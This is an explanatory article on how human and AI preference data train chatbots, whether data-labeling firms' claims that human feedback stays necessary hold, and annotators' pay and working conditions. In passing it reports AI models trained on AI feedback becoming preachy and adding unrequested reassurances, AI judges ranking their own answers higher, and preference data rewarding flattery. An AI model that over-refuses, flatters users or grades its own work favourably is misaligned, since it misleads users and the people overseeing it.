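# Data-labeling firms and annotators on whether AI still needs human preference data

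## How does human feedback enter an AI model, and who gives it?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Predicting text is not the same skill as answering questions well, so developers train the model further, using people who write good answers for it to imitate and judge the answers it produces. Many of these people work through data-labeling firms, which recruit people to write, rate or check data and sell the result to AI developers. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the best known. The workers are called labelers, raters, data workers or AI trainers, but the most general term is annotator.

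One of the firms' main products has been human preference data, records of which of two or more AI answers a person judged better. AI models can now make such judgments faster and more cheaply. The firms maintain that expert human feedback is still necessary, and they profit if developers believe them. Evaluating their claim requires some knowledge of where human judgments enter training and how they are used.

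### From a ranking to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from human preference data. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. The classic example for language models is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its older model GPT-3 some months before it released ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) divides the process into three steps.

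Annotators first wrote demonstrations, which were good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user types in). The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number used to predict how raters will choose.

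In the last step, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the first step's model kept it from optimizing for score alone. No person judged answers in this step, although the team could collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the cycle.

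The scores have an exact meaning. If answer A scores rA and answer B scores rB, the reward model's prediction is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being the one an annotator prefers. If one answer scores 1 point higher, its chance is about 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Adding ten points to every answer would change no prediction, because only the difference between scores matters. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it at the average score of the annotators' own demonstrations.

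The formula is a form of the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model assumes each item has a hidden positive strength, which people's choices noisily reflect. The chance that A wins is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, and writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score gives the formula above. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the reward model puts A one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 (the negative logarithm of 0.73) when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. The scores move further in the second case.

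A single score per answer cannot represent every pattern of preferences. If raters as a group prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits those preferences. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) cites this restriction as its reason to look for alternatives, while the textbook describes the formula as a useful approximation. Some newer methods drop the reward model. The most familiar, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model directly from the preference pairs. DPO still needs those pairs, so a developer can stop using reward models and continue buying preference data.

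### The forty contractors behind InstructGPT

About 40 contractors supplied the judgments for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace, after a screening test. The researchers measured how often candidates agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a rough cutoff of 75%. They also graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts, with a rough cutoff of 6 out of 7, and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

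The contractors who passed agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening was probably not what produced the agreement. (This 73% is a different quantity from the 73% in the formula. If raters split 73 to 27 over a pair, two of them will agree only about 61% of the time. Agreement of 73% corresponds to a split nearer 84 to 16, if all pairs are equally hard.)

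Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predicted the contractors' choices. The models were right 72.4% of the time for contractors whose choices had been used in training, and 69.6% of the time for contractors they had never seen. Two contractors agreed with each other about as often. So even in 2022, a model could stand in for a typical single rater on this kind of task after training on tens of thousands of human rankings.

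Raters preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The researchers cautioned that the model had learned something narrower than "human values". The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and most comparisons were labeled by only one person to save money. OpenAI's staff wrote the instructions, which had contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when grading the finished models.

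### AI feedback as the substitute

AI feedback means judgments of AI answers by another AI model instead of a person. Training on these judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The term comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its paper *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) set out to make a model harmless without any human labels identifying harmful answers. The paper observed that RLHF was already a step toward AI feedback, because the reward in its last step comes from a model.

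Their method has two stages. In the first, the model answers a provocative prompt, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train a model on the rewrites. In the second, a model reads a conversation, two possible answers labeled A and B, and one principle, such as choosing the answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. It then picks A or B. The probability it gives each letter becomes the label, so a label can record 80% for A rather than just A. The rest of the process is the same as in RLHF. The "constitution" of the title is the full list of principles, including 16 for the second stage.

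Human testers found the resulting models less harmful, at the same level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. Some of this advantage probably comes from a change in Anthropic's instructions. When it collected the human labels, it asked workers to pick the more harmless answer, and they often chose evasive ones. It later told the testers to prefer answers that engaged with the question and explained any refusal. With too much training, the models trained on AI feedback also became preachy and added stock phrases of reassurance to most answers.

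Anthropic still uses this approach. It published a new and much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that Claude uses the document to produce training data for its successors, including rankings of possible responses. These rankings are preference data made by a model instead of people.

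### Four uses of people

"Human feedback" covers at least four jobs, and the two studies from 2022 show how differently AI feedback affects each.

| Use of people | InstructGPT | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying training labels in bulk | Contractors' rankings on about 33,000 prompts | 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, beside 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness |
| Supplying a small reference set to calibrate AI judges | None, since no AI judge supplied labels | 438 comparisons that the researchers wrote and ranked |
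| Testing finished models | Contractors' ratings on prompts from new customers | More than 18,000 comparisons by crowdworkers from Surge AI |
| Deciding what counts as good | OpenAI's written instructions | 16 principles, plus the instructions to testers |

Anthropic's experiment automated half of the top row and left the other three rows to people. The reference set is tiny compared with the bulk labels, but it gave the researchers a reason to trust an AI judge. Models picked the better answer well over 90% of the time on its 221 older and easier questions, so the team wrote 217 harder ones. The episode of the evasive answers suggests how much can depend on deciding what counts as good. Anthropic had two kinds of model trained on human labels, one for helpfulness alone and one for harmlessness as well, and the gap in harmlessness between them was much smaller than in its earlier work. Bai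 and colleagues suspected that the new instruction to testers was the reason, though the testers had also changed, from mainly freelancers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk to workers from Surge AI.

A handful of people can decide this. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of Claude's 2026 constitution, with significant contributions from three colleagues. The public can also take part, as when Anthropic (2023) published a set of chatbot principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped choose. Neither approach requires a large permanent workforce of annotators.

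Human feedback can therefore be necessary for one use and not for another. A developer might stop buying labels in bulk but still depend on people to test its models, so evidence that it pays for testing would not show whether it needs preference data for training. Bai and colleagues' stated aim was to make human supervision more efficient and better targeted, which is good for the quality of oversight but less good for a firm that sells judgments in bulk.

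### Sama's workers in Kenya

The most famous report on annotators from this period describes work outside the InstructGPT steps. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with staff in Kenya. Around three dozen workers read and labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

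Three employees said Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. A passage could be more than 1,000 words long. All four told Perrigo the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of bestiality committed in front of a child. They were entitled to counseling, but described the sessions as rare and unhelpful.

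Sama disputed much of this. It said the quota was 70 passages a shift and the pay was $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, without specifying which jobs earned the higher amounts. It also said that the $12.50 had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors, and that licensed therapists were available at any time, one to one or in groups. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets, that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care, and that it had understood workers could decline any task without penalty. Perrigo had seen payslips, so his pay figures are better supported than the quota, on which the workers' account conflicts with the company's.

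The arrangement ended in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said this was because of a separate pilot project to collect images, for which OpenAI had sent instructions that included illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Sama's managers told employees that the arrangement ended because TIME had just published an exposé of the company's moderation work for Facebook. OpenAI later said the shortened contracts were worth about $150,000.

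The workers at Sama read one passage at a time and sorted it by type of toxicity. On Perrigo's account, none of them compared two answers and chose the better one. Their labels trained a detector, a program that flags toxic text, which OpenAI used to screen ChatGPT's output and to clean training data. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI system of this kind, with categories such as hateful content, violence and self-harm. The case shows that a leading developer relied on badly paid human labor. It leaves open whether the developer needed preference data, so it doesn't prove, as people often claim, that ChatGPT was built on human feedback in that sense.

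TIME's story did lend force to an ethical argument for AI feedback, that machines could read such material so that people need not. Anthropic had already made that argument in December 2022, when Bai and colleagues listed among their method's benefits that it might spare "an army of human red teamers", people who try to provoke a model into harmful answers, some "rather unsavory work". Anthropic's April 2023 policy memo, *Constitutional AI*, also says that the method does not require exposing crowdworkers to potentially offensive outputs. When the company presented Claude's constitution to the public that May, The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity* listed the strain on human raters first among the reasons it drew from the announcement.

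The relief was only partial. The announcement, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs*, says the model "received no human data on harmlessness". That is true of the labels, but the 2022 experiment also used 42,496 provocative prompts that people had written, many of them while trying to get a model to say something vile. Testing also needs people to write such prompts, and the memo acknowledges that the method does not replace testing before release. Bai and colleagues worried that developers who no longer need human feedback would release models that no person has properly observed.

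Sparing people the work also doesn't help those who depend on it for income. In an interview for CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), Perrigo said it would be good news if AI could take over content moderation, but added that the moderators would lose their jobs. Something similar had already happened at Sama in February 2022, when managers told staff that the company no longer wanted to expose them to explicit texts. The workers replied that they relied on this work to provide for their families. Most moved to lower-paying assignments without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit content, and the rest lost their jobs.

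## Why do data-labeling firms say human feedback stays necessary, and do their arguments hold?

Surge AI, which Edwin Chen founded in 2020, makes the broadest claim. In an August 2026 profile, Contrary Research says Surge was founded on the belief that people will have to help make AI safe, capable and aligned however the research advances. Chen also thinks synthetic data (training data that an AI model writes or labels) is often overrated, according to Weights & Biases, a software company that interviewed him for its podcast. Invisible Technologies, which also sells human data, predicts that human data and judgment will be central to training for the next decade.

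Alexandr Wang made a more modest case while he was chief executive of Scale AI. In *Unlocking AI's Future* (George and Wang, 2024), an interview with the investment firm a16z, he expected the best data to come from combining human experts with algorithms, including synthetic data made with human help. His example was a person using several tools in a row to solve a problem, which almost nobody had recorded and put online. Mercor's *When Humans Are Needed*, an undated guide for customers, recommends human data for surpassing the best current models, adding abilities they lack and measuring performance. A developer that only wants to catch up with those models may not need human data.

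These companies all profit from demand for human data, so their concessions deserve more weight than their predictions. Mercor's advice about catching up could cost it sales. Invisible could also lose sales by admitting that a fairly weak open-source model can now draft work that once needed a person, leaving the person only to tidy it up. The most direct test of the firms' case is to train models on each kind of data and compare the results.

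### Human and AI labels compared

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues found in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) that AI-made preference data trains small models at least as well as human data for the same money, and usually better. Human data did better on one of two tasks, but only with a budget more than ten times larger.

Earlier researchers had compared equal numbers of labels instead of equal budgets. Anthropic's 2022 experiment (Bai and colleagues) could not settle the matter because it replaced only the harmlessness labels. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) made a cleaner comparison. The team took pairs of answers that people had already compared, had PaLM 2 choose between the same answers, and trained one reward model on each set of labels.

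AI and human labels worked about equally well for training models to summarize and hold helpful conversations. Human judges preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback model. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. The judges also rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's replies harmless, compared with 76% of the human-feedback model's. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, but found that combining the two worked no better than using human labels alone. They still regarded carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

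PaLM 2's agreement with human raters is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tested it only on pairs of summaries where the human rater had felt confident, which are probably easier. It agreed with the human label on 78% of those pairs, slightly above the 73% to 77% agreement between people.

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models that are small by current standards, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For the synthetic data, one small model generated conversations with two endings each, and a larger model picked the better ending by a majority of 32 votes. A human comparison cost an estimated $1.30, and a synthetic one cost one or two cents. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Another AI model then judged the trained models' answers against reference answers.

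Synthetic data produced most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. One model's win rate fell from 88% to 79% at the $1,000 level. Human data barely helped at $1,000, but at $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models on helpfulness and for none on summarization. Averaged over repeat runs, splitting the $13,000 between the two kinds of data never beat using the better kind alone.

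The summarization result may exaggerate the weakness of human judgment. The models also learned to imitate each preferred answer, and the summaries in the human dataset date from 2020, so the old summaries could have held the models back as much as the labels did. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the answers the same. The human datasets also varied widely in quality, and one that inferred preferences from Reddit votes left every model worse than before training.

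For a large developer, $13,000 is trivial (Meta spent $150 million with Surge in 2024, according to Contrary Research). Such a buyer cares more about which data allows the highest performance, and in this experiment human data sometimes did. But a model with only 8 billion parameters wrote the synthetic data, and data from a stronger model might allow higher performance.

### Can a model surpass its teacher?

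Mercor argues in its guide that a developer generally can't surpass the best current model by training on synthetic data alone, because the new model inherits the errors and quirks of the model that generated the data. Invisible similarly warns that training one model on another's output produces "a knock-off version" with the original's blind spots.

This argument holds for pure imitation, because a student model trained to reproduce a teacher's answers scores best when it also reproduces the teacher's mistakes. Preference training instead selects among answers, and recognizing a good answer can be easier than producing one.

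Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly half the time. If it writes two independent answers, exactly one will be right half the time. A judge that picks the right one in three-quarters of those cases raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 62.5%, and training the model on the judge's choices can build in that improvement. The judge can even be the same model, if it judges better than chance.

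Lee and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They had a model rate answers from 1 to 10 and used the ratings as the reward for training an identical copy. Human judges preferred the trained copy's conversation to the original's 66% of the time.

A judge still can't correct errors that it fails to recognize. A verifiable reward, which is a training signal from an automatic check such as whether code passes its tests, avoids this problem by using information from outside the model. With a perfect check, the share of correct answers in the example rises to 75%, and a solution that no teacher produced can still pass. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that for mathematics and code, such rewards are cheaper and less subjective than rubrics, which are written grading criteria. Rubrics are more useful for qualities that no outside check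 can measure, such as how good an explanation is.

Amplify Partners, an investment firm looking for startups in this market, accepts that models can improve by themselves in code and mathematics. But it says human feedback is still needed in fields such as law and medicine, where no program can check the answer, because models can't assess what they don't know. This narrower argument is easier to defend, but Lee's result counts against it too, since no program can check whether a conversation is helpful either.

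### Biased judges, artificial and human

Mercor also warns that models favor their own style, so a model that ranks its own answers will add bias to the training data. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answer may actually be the best one. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a model's scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with their sources hidden. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so differences in quality cancelled out.

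All eight models favored their own work, by an average of 1.22 places in a list of eight. The bias was nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol and about a third of a place for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99% of competing answers, but the other models also ranked it first overall, and its bias was just under one place. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so the models were probably responding to something in the answers, such as style. Doctors have not finished ranking the same answers, so nobody yet knows which model's rankings are closest to theirs.

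This is a good reason not to let a model grade itself, but a weaker reason to hire people, because a developer can instead use a panel of judges from different companies, as Ansari and colleagues recommend. Even purpose-built reward models may not be neutral. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that they slightly favor answers from the language model they were built on, and that differences in their preference data don't explain this.

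People have biases of their own. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferences for long answers and for fluent but wrong ones among the common sources of error in preference data. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier research in which an assertive style swayed annotators. According to Contrary Research, Chen thinks Arena, a website where the public votes on AI answers, rewards formatting and emojis because voters don't read closely or check facts. This criticism helps him sell skilled annotators, but he is also conceding that ordinary people's preferences can be a poor guide.

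Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which reports on 50,769 votes up to June 2026, partly counters these criticisms of the public. Prolific, which also sells human data, had people in Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models about whatever mattered to them and choose a winner. Longer answers did not win more often. Flattery helped a little. Between equally strong models, a response one standard deviation more flattering than its rival won about 53% of the time, while a response one standard deviation better at achieving the person's goal won about 56%. An AI model scored both qualities, so any biases it has affect these figures.

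AI judges seem to favor longer answers. In Ansari's experiment, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in the rankings, although longer medical answers may also be more complete.

Prolific has published one result that counts against its own product. Pooling the votes for all models makes flattery look more than twice as rewarding as it is, so a reward model trained on the pooled votes would learn to flatter too much.

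### Learning what people value

Invisible writes that human data will define a model's objectives, limits, tone and trade-offs. That information ultimately seems to have to come from people, since even an AI judge's standard for a good answer derives from human writing and choices. But the number of labels a developer has to buy depends on what it uses annotators for.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgment to many cases, providing evidence about something the designers don't know, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. An AI model that follows instructions accurately can extend the designers' judgment, but it can replace human evidence only to the extent that it predicts people well. Even accurate predictions don't give a model the public's authority, just as a forecast can't replace an election.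 But people can exercise that authority without rating thousands of answers. They can choose principles for a model to apply, as about 1,000 Americans did in a 2023 Anthropic project.

How well models predict people depends on the test. Prolific could predict its participants' choices only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing an AI judge both responses, and even the person's past reasoning, changed the result by about one percentage point. Prolific has not tested how often people would repeat their own choices, so some of the remaining 34% may be inconsistency that another person couldn't predict either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on data that people and AI curated together agreed with human judgments 81.2% of the time on its developers' internal test.

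Where AI labels are poor, a modest number of human ones can correct them. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, took existing human preference data and reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a bad AI judge. For 20% of the pairs, they kept the true label alongside the unreliable one. This reference set shows how far the unreliable labels mislead training, and the correction subtracts that amount:

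corrected loss = loss on AI labels − (reference loss with AI labels − reference loss with human labels)

Loss is the penalty that training tries to minimize. A model trained in this way beat reference summaries 78.8% of the time, close to the 80.4% for a model trained entirely on true labels. A model trained on a mix of the two kinds of label won 65.0% of the time. Mixing brought no benefit to Lee's team or Banerjee's, possibly because they also pooled the data without using the human part to correct the rest.

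Randomly reversed labels are probably easier to correct than the systematic bias of a real AI judge. In the summarization test, the correction closed about 90% of the gap between simple mixing and true labels. It closed only 50% to 60% in a conversation task where a weak AI model supplied the unreliable labels and a stronger AI model stood in for people.

These results support keeping a human reference set but don't show how large it should be. Xia and colleagues used 20% of their data, while Anthropic checked its AI judge with 438 comparisons. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024), an older study of fact-checking and question answering, found that adding as few as 125 human examples improved models trained only on synthetic data. Replacing up to 90% of the human data with synthetic data did little damage, but replacing the last 10% did a lot. It is unknown whether the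 same proportions apply to preference data.

### When models outperform the experts

The firms argue that developers need more expert judges as tasks become harder. Invisible says that demand for high-quality human data in specialized fields keeps rising as AI improves, and that real experts are scarce. Amplify Partners gives the example of two long pieces of code with only subtle differences, which a senior engineer might have to compare.

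The argument works as long as the expert knows better than the model. An expert who prefers the worse of two answers teaches the model to give worse answers, and the best models already outperform experts in some work. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. At least two experts attempted each of eight AI research problems, choosing the experiments and interpreting the results while an AI coding agent did the programming. AI models then attempted the same problems with the same coding agent and limits on computing time.

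Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for their quick feedback and easily verified results. An automatic score measured performance, so nobody needed an expert's opinion of the experiments.

Experts do better where no such score exists, although the evidence is thin. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. The test has only 92 pairs and predates Opus 5.5. It also measures agreement with experts without checking their choices against outcomes.

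The experts' disagreements are a problem for anyone selling their judgments one at a time. The researchers in Baig's study agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. Agreement reached 68% after they talked in pairs and the team kept only strong preferences. The 77% comes from a further selection of proposals with clearly different scores. Some of the early disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, which a second look can fix, but others were real differences over whether a technique would work. A single expert's quick preference is therefore weak evidence on the questions that can't be checked automatically.

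Help from AI can make expert judgments more reliable. Amplify Partners cites OpenAI's finding that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT, a model that critiques ChatGPT's code, outperformed unaided reviewers 60% of the time. Experts can also write tests for models instead of judging their answers. Each TasteVal problem took about 30 hours to design and implement, and a model's score on it remains useful even after the model surpasses the people who wrote the problem.

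## What do AI developers still buy from people, and what do annotators say?

Developers' purchases are also evidence, since a company that didn't need human data would have little reason to buy it. The most detailed figures are Mercor's. According to financial documents seen by The Information, a technology news outlet, Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

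Gross revenue is what customers pay before Mercor pays its contractors. Contractors receive about two-thirds of it, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report. Mercor's gross margin, the share left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was 33% in the second quarter, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. If that forecast is right, contractors will then receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, so Mercor's sales could grow much faster than the amount of human work it buys.

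Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, puts Mercor's annualized gross revenue at $3 billion at the end of October, a figure that projects recent sales over a full year. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

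Estimates for the wider market are rougher. Hovde (2025) writes in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* that each leading AI developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese developers pay American data-labeling firms about $500 million a year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces that number to two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts China's total budget for core advanced data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. The two estimates of Chinese spending may cover different kinds of data, but both look uncertain, and neither separates preference data from other data.

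### Why Scale AI lost customers

A single firm's sales can fall even when developers want as much human data as before. In 2025, Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google, Scale's largest customer, then planned to leave because Meta's rivals feared that their research plans would leak. Data Phoenix reports that other developers also cut ties and that Mercor benefited. Even Meta increasingly turned to Surge and Mercor for data, according to Moneyoval. Much of the money had moved to other suppliers of human data.

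Scale had problems before the deal too. *Feeding the machine* puts Scale's reported 2024 revenue at $870 million, compared with more than $1 billion for Surge. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that customers have sometimes cut their spending on data-labeling firms, and that these firms are important to AI developers but not absolutely crucial.

*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor itself later lost Meta's business after a security breach. Mercor's revenue kept growing anyway.

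### From choosing answers to writing the test

What developers buy has also changed. In *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), another Huxiu article, Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, says workers once sorted spam and marked stop signs in photographs, and later chose the best of several chatbot answers. Now, he says, people with doctorates and medals from mathematics olympiads write out solutions and decide how to grade them.

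*You Could Be Next*, an investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine, explains why. According to the extracts in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, training on graded answers produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code works. Developers therefore began paying professionals to write equally exacting tests for other kinds of work, at a total cost of billions of dollars. This supports the firms' claim that developers need experts, but it also suggests developers found ordinary preference data inadequate.

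Many of the new tests run inside a reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace in which a model practices tasks. In an example from 虎嗅网, a boss writes only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to meet someone. The vendor builds an email system, a calendar and a booking site, and the model has to work out whom the boss means, find a free day and arrange the trip. The environment has to respond to each action and reset before the next attempt. Software can confirm that an email went out but can't easily judge whether the trip is well planned, so experts write a rubric for that, sometimes with more than 100 criteria.

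A smaller rubric shows how a written standard becomes a reward. Suppose a model in training must write a memo advising a mining company on whether to enter the data-center business. A financial analyst writes four criteria and gives each a weight. The model writes two memos, and a second model checks them against the criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the project's return correctly | 4 | Yes | No |
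| Uses the electricity price in the supplied contract | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies the biggest risk, that no customer has signed up | 2 | No | Yes |
| Fits on two pages | 1 | No | Yes |

A memo's reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all the criteria. Memo A earns (4 + 3) / 10 = 0.7 and memo B earns (3 + 2 + 1) / 10 = 0.6, so training makes memos like A more likely. If the analyst had given the risk a weight of 4 and the calculation a weight of 2, A would have earned 0.5 and B 0.8, and training would have made memos like B more likely.

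Human judgment goes into the task, the criteria and the weights. The model then grades each memo against each criterion, so the analyst never compares memos. A model can grade thousands of memos with one rubric, whereas a preference label covers a single pair. People may still check the results. The investigation found some workers who graded other workers' rubrics and others who applied rubrics to chatbot answers themselves.

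Developers can also do this work in-house. bayesiansapien (2026) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert as saying, in a discussion of Chinese developers, that the data on sale is relatively poor and that building environments or data internally is often better. Cai writes in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that some developers build the environment themselves and ask vendors only for data that fits it. Outsiders often can't tell who buys what. 虎嗅网 reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, rarely buys data from outside, but EconoTimes reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis believes environments from Surge played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking.

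### Direct ratings at OpenAI and Google

Developers still pay people to rate answers. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of possible replies. According to the documents, the work includes training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

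This is close to what roughly 40 contractors did for InstructGPT in 2022, but it involves many more people. When a contractor rates two replies to the same prompt differently, those replies can serve as a preference pair. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

The work puts users' privacy at risk, and most users probably don't know that a stranger may read their conversations. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal details, but the company acknowledges that the filter misses some. Contractors sometimes also see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which can include where the user lives.

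Google's raters do similar work. For a Guardian investigation reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025), Varsha Bansal spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. One described reading a prompt and two responses, then choosing the one that better fit the guidelines. Google said such ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If that is accurate, Google was buying tests of its models rather than training data.

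The workers also gave reasons to doubt the quality of the ratings. One had her time limit cut from 30 minutes to 15, though she had to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words or more. Another had to check answers about astrophysics and mathematics without knowing either subject. When two raters disagreed, they met to resolve it, and one worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. Agreement reached this way would make the data look more reliable than it is.

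### What annotators say about pay and security

Annotators' pay varies widely in the United States. The largest group of US annotators in these accounts is the 160 data workers surveyed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. 86% worried about meeting their financial obligations, and 25% relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The sample is small and a union helped run the survey, so the percentages may not hold for the whole workforce.

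GlobalLogic's raters started at $16 an hour, or $21 for the more specialized "super raters". Mercor's contractors earned an average of $85 an hour in 2025, according to Data Phoenix. But a high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $930 a week per contractor, or about 11 hours of work at the 2025 rate.

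The Verge and New York Magazine's reporter interviewed more than 30 people in this business, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a long Chinese translation of the resulting article. Nearly all the Mercor workers interviewed said that demands rose, deadlines shortened and pay fell as a project went on. A woman using the name Katya had lost work in content marketing to AI. She liked her first Mercor project, writing ideal answers and rubrics, but the company canceled it days after she started, while she was saving to rent an apartment. A later project paid $8 an hour less for almost the same work, and she also had to find questions the AI model got wrong.

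Chris, a television writer, worked under software that timed him to the second. He was afraid of being dropped, so he turned the timer off while he read instructions and whenever he went over the time limit, and worked those hours without pay.

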